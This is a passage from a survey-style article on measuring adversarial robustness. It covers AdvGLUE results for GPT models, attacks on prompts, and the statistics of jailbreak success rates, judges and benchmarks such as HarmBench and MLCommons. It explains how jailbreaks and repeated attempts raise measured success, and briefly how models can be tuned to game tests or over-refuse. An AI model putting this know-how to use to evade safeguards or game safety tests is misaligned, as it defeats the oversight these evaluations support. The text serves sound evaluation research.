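where each row of X is one word's vector. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual. On SST-2, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. The next best defence reached 18.1%, though the comparison left out FreeLB++.

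Part of the gain comes from randomness. PuRe finds the direction with a randomised approximation. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was only 24.5%. On MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases, accuracy under the attack was 2.3% without a defence, 3.9% with the exact calculation and 17.2% with the randomised one. The exact version also had lower clean accuracy on MRPC, so hiding the scores may not explain the whole difference. An attacker could counter the randomness by sending each text several times and averaging the scores, which the default attacks do not do.

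Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks all predate 2021 and that their models have fewer than a billion weights. PuRe also helped Qwen2.5, a generative language model, much less. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%.

The PuRe comparison also shows that little of TextDefender's ranking carries over to other conditions. SAFER added 29 points to BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, but only 1.3 points on SST-2 in this comparison. The SST-2 texts are much shorter, and TextFooler's default settings don't limit the share of words it can change.

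### The order of checks for a defence claim

A tester can start with checks that need only the published results and leave the most laborious until last.

1. Compare the defended model with an undefended version of the same model, on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.
2. Confirm that both models faced the same attack with the same limits. If possible, loosen the limits and see whether the advantage remains.
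3. Find out whether the developer used the attacker's synonyms or trained on the test attack. If so, repeat the test with other synonyms and another attack.
4. Compare the two models' average confidence, correct the temperature and attack again.
5. If the defence is random or uses voting, average the raw scores over repeated calls and also try a label-only attack.
6. Give the defended model texts that fooled the undefended one. If these fool it more often than a fresh attack does, the defence is probably obstructing the search.
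7. Ask someone who knows how the defence works to design an attack against it.

Checks 4 to 7 are unnecessary when a certified defence faces attacks that stay inside the certified set. The tester should instead examine the synonym list and judge how easily a real attacker could use words that are not on it.

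## Running the classic tests on instruction-tuned models

A language model such as ChatGPT can classify texts without being fine-tuned for the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Because the model was trained to follow written instructions, a tester can tell it to label a review positive or negative and read the reply. TextFooler and AdvGLUE were designed for fine-tuned classifiers, so using them to test a prompted model requires choices that testing a fine-tuned BERT doesn't.

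### What changes with a prompt

The wording of the instruction becomes part of the system under test, so two testers can get different accuracies from the same model and texts if they word their instructions differently.

An instruction-tuned model replies in free text, so a program has to turn the reply into a label. The model may answer "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative, or it may decline to answer. If the tester counts such replies as wrong, the score doesn't distinguish between misreading the text and ignoring the instructions. If the tester leaves them out, a model that declines difficult texts can get a higher score.

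Most attacks in TextAttack and OpenAttack also need a confidence score. When the service returns token probabilities, or the tester has the weights, the probability of a label can serve as one:

p(y | I, x) = p(y_1 | I, x) × p(y_2 | I, x, y_1) × …,

where I is the instruction, x is the text and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens that spell the label. Many commercial services return only the reply. A tester could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but if 90 of 100 replies say "positive", the estimated confidence of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. That is too coarse to detect the small drops that guide TextFooler, and ranking the words of a 20-word text this way would take 2,100 calls. The practical choices are label-only attacks, surrogate attacks and stored texts. Most published tests of these models use stored texts.

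### ChatGPT on AdvGLUE and ANLI

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested the version of ChatGPT from 13 February 2023. OpenAI did not yet offer programmatic access to it, which kept the test small. They used 576 items from AdvGLUE's public development set and 1,200 from the third round of ANLI. These are some of the error rates in per cent:

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI |
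|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa | 66.9 | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
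| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

ChatGPT had the lowest error rate on every dataset, though its lead over Flan-T5 on SST-2 was only one text out of 148. Its average accuracy on the five AdvGLUE tasks was 70.1%.

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they are evidently plain error rates, since they match whole numbers of errors out of all the items, such as 59 of 148 for ChatGPT on SST-2 and 39 of 121 on MNLI. The results don't include accuracy on the unaltered originals. In one printed example, the question is "What is the minimum required if you want to teach in Canada?", and the sentence states that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree. The attack added a random user name. ChatGPT replied that the sentence answers the question, which many readers would accept but which contradicts the stored label. Without ChatGPT's reply to the original,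 nobody can tell whether the user name had any effect.

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical error rates on all six datasets, although BLOOM is almost 30 times the size of GPT-J. Flan-T5 shares three of those rates. Most likely, these models gave one fixed answer to every item in a task, or the parsing rule assigned them one. A copying error could also explain the two identical rows. Wang, Hu and colleagues processed some replies by hand because the generative models' output was hard to control. Much of the table may therefore show which models could answer in the required form.

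### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, included the missing baseline. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's test set and on the corresponding unaltered GLUE texts. They also varied the prompt. One version had a basic task description, another had more detailed instructions, and a third warned the model that an adversary might have added typos or replaced synonyms. These are the averages in per cent, with the fall calculated from them:

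| Model and prompt | Originals | Altered texts | Fall | Replies outside the permitted labels, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 83.7 | 74.8 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, warning | 88.3 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, basic | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 74.2 | 63.2 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5, warning | 78.5 | 64.1 | 14.4 | 9.8 |

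The best fine-tuned model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 65.8% on the same average, 26.9 points below its score on the unaltered texts. GPT-3.5 was therefore about as accurate on altered texts as a model trained for the tasks, but its accuracy fell much less because it was lower on the unaltered texts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompts had no significant influence on robustness, but there was a large effect on QQP that is not visible in the averages. Under the detailed prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 56.2% on altered question pairs and from 85.4% to 61.1% on the originals. The detailed prompt made GPT-3.5 worse at recognising duplicate questions in general, and a tester who had not run the originals could easily have blamed the attack.

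With the warning, GPT-3.5 gave answers outside the permitted labels for almost one in ten altered texts, and it often objected that a sentence was jumbled or unclear. If those replies count as wrong, the warning lowers accuracy from 67.4% to 64.1%. Excluding them gives roughly 69% with the basic prompt and 71% with the warning, so the ranking of the two prompts depends on the scoring rule. GPT-4 seldom refused, but it often called a sentence neutral when that was not an option.

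GPT-4's error rate also varied with the type of alteration. It was 9.4% on TextBugger's typing errors, 24.9% on TextFooler's synonyms, and 37.2% on items where StressTest had appended a tautology. AdvGLUE's word changes were chosen to fool surrogate BERT models, and GPT-4 made errors on them less often than on irrelevant additions.

### AdvGLUE++ and its newer surrogates

To find texts that would trouble newer models more, Wang, Chen and colleagues built AdvGLUE++. They attacked three open models that follow instructions: Alpaca, with 7 billion weights, and Vicuna and StableVicuna, with 13 billion each. They took source texts from GLUE's development sets and ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, using the probability of each candidate label given the prompt as the score. They then gave the altered texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are GPT-4's accuracies, with GPT-3.5's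 average for comparison:

| Texts | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, first set | MNLI, second set | QNLI | RTE | Average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, from Alpaca | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, from Vicuna | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 31.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
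| AdvGLUE++, from StableVicuna | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

GPT-4 averages 15 to 23 points lower on the new texts, and its lead over GPT-3.5 is smaller. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer that both models remain vulnerable to strong attacks, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

GPT-4 did better on the sentiment texts in AdvGLUE++ than on those in AdvGLUE. The largest losses are on QQP and RTE, which both have two labels. Random guessing would get about half the items right, yet GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each scored below 25% on the QQP texts made from Alpaca. Changing a word in one of two duplicate questions can easily give them different meanings, and a model that then labels them as different is marked wrong. Readers removed more than half of the word-level alterations they reviewed for AdvGLUE, but the main text of *DecodingTrust* mentions no such check for AdvGLUE++.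 Without QQP, the drop in GPT-4's average on the Alpaca texts shrinks from 22.5 points to 13.2.

The baseline is also less exact for the new sets than for AdvGLUE. Wang, Chen and colleagues calculated the fall on each new set by subtracting GPT-4's accuracy from 87.6%, its accuracy on the original examples behind AdvGLUE. But the attacks on the three surrogates probably succeeded on different originals, and GPT-4 may have found some of those harder.

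Some subsets seem to be tiny. The paper highlights a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5 on the second MNLI set, using texts generated with Vicuna. Neighbouring entries of 76.92%, 88.24% and 81.82% match 10/13, 15/17 and 9/11, so the 100% may be based on only a few texts.

### Altering the instruction instead of the text

An attack can also change the instruction instead of the text. *PromptRobust* (2023) tests typing errors, synonyms and differences in style, and concludes that language models of the time were not robust enough to them. The benchmark was originally called PromptBench, a name that now belongs to a broader evaluation library. *PromptBench* (2023) describes the library's seven attacks on prompts. Six, including TextFooler, DeepWordBug and CheckList, are familiar from classifier testing, and the seventh rewrites the whole instruction. According to the survey *AI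 Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), word-level changes did the most damage.

Searching for a harmful instruction takes more model calls than searching for a harmful text. One instruction applies to every input, so the attack has to score each altered wording on a sample of texts. With 100 texts per wording, testing 150 wordings takes 15,000 calls. *PromptRobust* used samples instead of full datasets to limit computation.

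The threat also differs, because an outsider who submits a review to a classifier normally can't edit the operator's instruction. Attacks on the instruction mostly measure how much accuracy depends on an operator's careless or unlucky wording, and random variations may measure this better than the worst wording a search can find. The altered instructions also need checking, because one that no longer names the permitted labels describes a different task.

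In PromptAttack, as the survey describes it, the victim model writes an adversarial example against itself. The tester gives it an original text, the attacker's objective and guidance on what to change. The method needs no confidence scores, so it suits services that return only text. But the model may be wrong about whether its change preserved the correct label, so people still have to read the results.

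### Scores for models from 2025 and 2026

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ on more than 120 language models as part of a larger set of safety tests. This table gives averages over the five tasks, calculated from their results, and three of the AdvGLUE++ tasks separately:

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | SST-2 in AdvGLUE++ | QQP in AdvGLUE++ | RTE in AdvGLUE++ |
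|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, preview | 85.4 | 68.9 | 86.2 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 83.3 | 67.1 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 | 83.4 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 82.1 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 73.8 | 48.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 77.9 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

The paper's leaderboard uses shorter names, such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but its appendix identifies the models as these smaller versions. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the companies' largest models would perform.

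The AdvGLUE items appear to be the same 576 that Wang, Hu and colleagues used, since the number matches and the percentages fit the same counts per task. GPT-4o's average is only one point above that of the February 2023 ChatGPT, and on MNLI it scores much lower, 50.4% compared with 67.8%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be that much worse at the task, so differences in prompts and scoring probably account for some of the gap.

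On RTE in AdvGLUE++, all 20 models in the detailed results scored between 42% and 58%, although the same models scored between 78% and 96% on RTE in AdvGLUE. The models differ widely in ability, yet all scored close to the guessing rate on AdvGLUE++, which suggests that many of its labels are wrong. If an attack had changed the correct answer to half the items, even a perfect model would score 50%. People could test this by relabeling a few hundred items.

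Deniz and colleagues describe AdvGLUE as the clean condition, but its texts are altered too, so these results have no clean baseline. In their most striking finding, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 56.9 for adversarial robustness, while a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. They attribute the drop to that training, which they argue makes the model oversensitive to small changes. But an oversensitive model should still get many two-label items right by chance. A score of 2.6 looks more like a failure to give answers that the scorer recognised, perhaps because the model's reasoning reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. They also found that the retrained model's internal representations differ greatly from the original's, but this doesn't show that the altered texts caused the errors. Running both models on the unaltered texts would test whether they did.

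Someone could also deliberately make a stored test favour particular models by looking for changes to its questions that lower one model's score more than its competitors' scores. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) addresses attacks of this kind.

### Why newer models score better

In the Qwen3.5 family, the combined score on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ rises from 52.2 with 0.8 billion weights to 65.1 with 4 billion, but only to 69.8 with 27 billion and 69.2 with 122 billion. Without a baseline on unaltered text, even the early rise could be because larger models are better at the tasks in general, rather than more resistant to altered text.

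Wang, Hu and colleagues credit instruction tuning for Flan-T5's performance against larger models. Flan-T5 clearly beat BLOOM on SST-2 and MNLI, but its error rates on the other three AdvGLUE tasks are identical to BLOOM's, so the gain may come partly from giving answers in the right format.

Exposure to the test data is a weaker explanation for the 2023 results on AdvGLUE's test set than for later ones, because the altered test texts were hidden when OpenAI released the March 2023 models. Those models may have been trained on the original GLUE texts, but that would probably raise clean accuracy as well. Newer models may have seen AdvGLUE++ and the public development set with its labels. Their poor scores on RTE and QQP suggest that they have not memorised AdvGLUE++, since a model that had memorised the labels would score points even where the labels are wrong.

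These studies also did not search for texts that fool GPT-4 or Gemini specifically. This probably explains much of the high AdvGLUE scores, because TextFooler's texts fooled GPT-4 more often when the surrogate model was newer. GPT-4's error rate on these texts rose from 24.9% on AdvGLUE to between 28.9% and 57.2% on AdvGLUE++, though invalid texts may have contributed to the rise.

Different comparisons would test these explanations:

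| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Models of several sizes with the same training, on texts that all of them first label correctly | Larger models lose fewer of these texts |
| Instruction tuning | A model before and after tuning, scored by label probabilities so that the form of the reply doesn't matter | The tuned model loses fewer texts |
| Exposure | Stored texts and newly written ones, with the same attacks and the same human check | The model loses more of the new texts |
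| Attacks that do not adapt | Stored texts and a fresh attack on the model, under the same constraints | The fresh attack finds many more valid failures |

### How to run a fair test

*Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models on three AdvGLUE++ tasks, pairs each altered text with its original. Its measure is the average of

[f(x_i) = y_i] − [f(x_i′) = y_i],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. This pairing controls for the difficulty of the originals, but the average can hide some of the changes. Suppose a model labels 200 pairs like this (the numbers are invented):

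| | Altered text right | Altered text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls 10 points, from 90% on the clean texts to 80% on the altered ones. The alterations broke 30 of the 180 correct answers, a success rate of 16.7%. A study that reported only the error rate on altered texts would report 20%. Ten wrong answers became right, which shows that small changes can move this model in either direction, so some of the 30 failures may also be due to instability.

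A fair run on a prompted model could follow these steps:

1. Write several prompts and choose the parsing rule before looking at any results on altered texts. Use the same prompts for the originals.
2. Check on the originals that the model can answer in the required form and has enough room to finish its reasoning. Accuracy far below guessing usually means that the scoring has failed.
3. Run every original and every altered text with each prompt. Repeat some of the originals to see how often the answer changes when the text does not.
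4. Report refusals and other replies outside the permitted labels separately, and give accuracy both with and without them.
5. Ask people to label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the stored labels or the model's answers, especially for sentence pairs.
6. Add newly written texts that the model can't have seen in training, and attack the model directly with a stated query budget. If only the reply is available, use a label-only attack.
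7. Record the exact model version, the date, the full prompts and the sampling settings, since a provider can change the model behind a name without notice.

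## What carries over to measuring jailbreak robustness

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its training should make it refuse. Testers summarise jailbreak tests with an attack success rate, as they do for attacks on classifiers, and each of the four parts of an attack has a counterpart:

| Part | Attack on a classifier | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | The label is wrong | A judge decides that the free-text answer complies with the harmful request |
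| Transformation | Change words or characters | Change the request in any way, or repeat it unchanged |
| Constraints | The text keeps its meaning and grammar | A user could actually send the text |
| Search method | Decide which alterations to try, and in what order | Mostly, decide how many attempts to make and which answers to count |

The requirement that altered text keep its original meaning largely disappears for jailbreaks, because there is no correct label to preserve. An altered request can be unreadable as long as the answer is useful to the attacker. Instead, the judge has to check whether the answer matches the meaning of the original request rather than the altered one.

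Attacks can violate even the remaining constraint. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety evaluations of language models are unreliable. They found that widely used attack code often produces inputs containing control symbols that no user could type into a chat.

Another difference is that people disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. It can mean that the model did not refuse, that it attempted the harmful task, or that its answer would actually help someone do harm.

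A chat model may also refuse a request once and comply the next time, so sending the same text again counts as a new attempt.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Three choices fix that probability:

- the success criteria, which state what answers count as harmful
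- the distribution of goals, which states what harmful requests the result should cover
- the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed

Comparing two success rates is meaningful if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each test validly measures its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a medical trial, where nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

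Jailbreak studies make this kind of comparison when they allow different numbers of attempts. Let p(q) be the chance that a single answer to request q is a success. With one attempt per request, the test estimates the average of p(q) over all requests. If the tester makes K independent attempts and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the test estimates the average of

1 − (1 − p(q))^K.

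If each attempt at a request has an independent 5% chance of jailbreaking the model, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, even though the model is no less safe than it was with one attempt.

That calculation assumes the same 5% success rate for every request. If 5 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do, the average is also 5%, but it stays at 5% after 50 attempts. Other mixtures with a 5% average give 50-attempt rates between 5% and 92%. Converting a single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate therefore requires results for the individual requests.

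Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a paper by Huang and co-authors, which reports an 89% success rate for a new attack, Generation Exploitation, against a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. For each request, the new attack got 392 answers and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed for 98% of requests. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would give GCG 392 attempts as well.

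To find out how much repetition matters, Chouldechova and colleagues ran a new experiment with the same 100 requests. They collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 generation settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, for a total of about 240,000 answers per model. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success among their 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

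The results for individual requests explain the difference. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. The average barely changed, but many of the requests with a small chance succeeded after repeated attempts.

Repetition can also make a jailbreak method look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods at about 50 attempts per request, but tried each plain request only once. On a small Llama 2 model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 31% for the single plain attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model.

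To show that a model can fail, a tester needs only one answer that people confirm is harmful, so some tests don't require a rate.

### Invalid requests and judge errors

Even when a tester has defined the right quantity, the measurement can be wrong because some of the test requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues found that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the plain requests, and with more than 80% in some categories. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found some that no reasonable reading of a provider's policy would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Counting compliance with an acceptable request as a successful jailbreak resembles counting a text attack as successful when the alteration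 has changed a review's correct label.

Judges also make mistakes. If α is the true success probability, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, and a judge catches 90% of successes but flags 20% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 failures, so the test reports 27%. The judge is right about 81% of the answers, yet two thirds of the successes it reports are false.

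The same judge would report 55% for a model with a true rate of 50%. It overstates the safer model's rate by much more, which shrinks the difference between the two models from 40 points to 28.

A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the first system wrongly looks safer.

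Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated attempts make false flags more damaging. If a model refuses all 50 attempts at each request and the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals at random, 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99^50) will have at least one flagged answer.

### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four models, using 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's test set. They tested four judges on a balanced sample, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help, because the scores of a judge called JailJudge hardly separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

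The judges' accuracy of about 50% was measured on a selected set of answers and may not hold on ordinary test data. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily. It also selected answers that had misled one judge and were therefore likely to mislead similar ones, much as AdvGLUE selected texts that had fooled BERT.

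The study is stronger evidence about flagged answers, which determine a success rate. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22%, so most of the successes StrongREJECT reported in this sample were false. (The paper reverses the percentages, but its counts and its description of the ratings support 22%.)

Other judges miss successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models judge the same 900 answers by the same written rules. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, labelled most of the compliant answers "evasive". Without those three, the range was 12.2% to 24.8%.

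On a second set of 900 answers, one of the small models never used the compliance label but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the answers. Agreement was high because the reference judge had labelled 71.6% of the answers as refusals, so a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have looked almost as reliable. The reference judge was also a language model, but human annotators who labelled a sample found more compliance than it did, so the small judges' low compliance rates are unlikely to be right.

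These errors can change comparisons between attacks as well as between models. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, score more than 5.2 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models, though the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

### What the benchmarks standardise

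Jailbreak benchmarks try to remove some of these differences by keeping the requests, the judge and the way of counting the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the three compared here. MLCommons is an organisation that develops shared tests for AI systems.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 in the test set | 100, in ten categories | 264, in eleven categories |
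| Margin of error for a rate near 50%, one answer per request | 5 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| Judge | A Llama 2 model trained for the task | Llama 3 with 70 billion weights | Several language models, which MLCommons doesn't name |
| Main result | Success rate | Success rate, with the queries and tokens used | Change from plain to attacked requests |
| Attack prompts | Public | Public | Withheld |

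HarmBench provides a common test for attack methods and models. It also shows that measured attack success depends on the length of the model's answer, so a comparison needs the same length limit for every model.

JailbreakBench puts more emphasis on reproducibility and requires submitters to publish their attack prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that the benchmark's requests fall into categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, with ten requests in each. Counting queries and tokens shows whether a higher success rate came from using more of them.

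The MLCommons test sends each request to a model plainly and in altered forms. Its main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe answers for plain requests minus the share for altered ones. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe. The two scales distinguish an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it from one that merely fails to condemn it.

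Maple and colleagues tested eight models with openly available weights and report results for eleven attacks. These are the percentages of unsafe answers in some of the categories:

| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
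| All eleven categories | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

The largest gaps are in categories where models almost always refused the plain request. With 24 requests per category and eight models, the 1.56% for violent crimes is only 3 answers out of 192.

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but was negative for three of the five larger ones. The larger models may have recognised the attacks, or failed to understand the altered requests and given harmless replies. The judge may also have failed to understand some of the answers. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

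When Maple and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The human-labelled sample probably contained far fewer plain refusals, so its error rates can't be used to correct the published results. The human labels are also limited, since nine people labelled 40 answers and one person labelled the other 819.

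The choice of attack settings also favours some models. Maple and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on three models. One of these, a version of Qwen 2.5, was also among the eight they tested, so its gap may be too large, just as BERT's score on AdvGLUE was probably too low.

### Remedies and the text-attack problems they answer

Most of the proposed remedies have a counterpart in the problems of testing classifiers:

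| Problem in text attacks | Counterpart in jailbreak tests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One run could yield 60%, 67% or 80%, depending on the denominator | One paper counts single answers and another the best of hundreds | Define the quantity first, and report single-attempt and many-attempt rates separately |
| Random word choices could match a real search method | Repeating the plain request can match many jailbreak methods | Compare each method with the same number of plain attempts |
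| Attacks took credit for texts whose correct label had changed | Judges count harmless answers as successes | Have people read about 100 answers for each new attack or defence |
| Attacks distorted texts more for some models than for others | Judges make more errors on some models' answers | Measure judge errors separately for each model and attack |
| Studies reported errors on altered texts without the originals | A model may already comply with the plain request | Test both and report the change |
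| Some results came from only 100 texts | Some studies use as few as 40 requests | Use the whole dataset and report the uncertainty |
| A defence could lower clean accuracy | A defence can make a model refuse harmless requests | Report refusals of harmless requests next to the success rate |

When a tester knows the judge's error rates, the earlier formula can run backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

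For the judge that reported 27%, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%, which is the true rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. That gives 27% × 1/3, or 9%, which is below the true rate because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

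Testing plain and altered requests together removes only part of the judge's error. With the same judge, a true rise from 5% to 15% would be measured as 23.5% to 30.5%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. If the attack also changes the style of the answers, the judge's error rates may change with it, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges because it shows how much a result depends on the judge. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The paper also selected 41 requests whose answers are easier to judge, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. A test limited to those requests covers fewer kinds of harm, so it estimates a different quantity.

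Bin Safi proposes an easy check, which is to publish how often each judge used each label. If a judge labeled no answers compliant and hundreds evasive, readers would know to inspect the evasive ones.

Sample size is the easiest problem to quantify. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and Beyer and colleagues note that the real uncertainty is probably larger. They also acknowledge that large datasets could exclude researchers with little computing power, because strong attacks need many model calls, and that 50 requests are enough to detect a very large effect.

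### Whether a fixed test invites tuning

A standard test makes results easier to compare, but developers can also tune a model to it by training on public attack prompts or adjusting the model's answers to suit a public judge. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained on one dataset's requests looks more robust on requests from the same source. They also cite R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, which held up fairly well against similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR, a different kind of attack.

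A developer could also teach a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. The model's score under attack would improve, although it might be no better at recognising harmful requests. Maple and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the negative gaps. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same altered forms would show whether this is the reason.

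MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the details of its judge, but lets authorised reviewers inspect them. This makes direct tuning to the benchmark harder, but most outside researchers can't check the results or find errors in the prompts. Indirect tuning is still possible because the benchmark uses only known types of attack and takes its plain requests from a public practice set.

Beyer and colleagues suggest separate data for training and testing, and new test sets at regular intervals, such as every quarter. New sets are harder to tune for, but they make progress difficult to track. The average gap in the MLCommons benchmark was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions. To measure progress, a tester would have to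 run the older models on the new test as well, and would still need an attack adapted to the defence.
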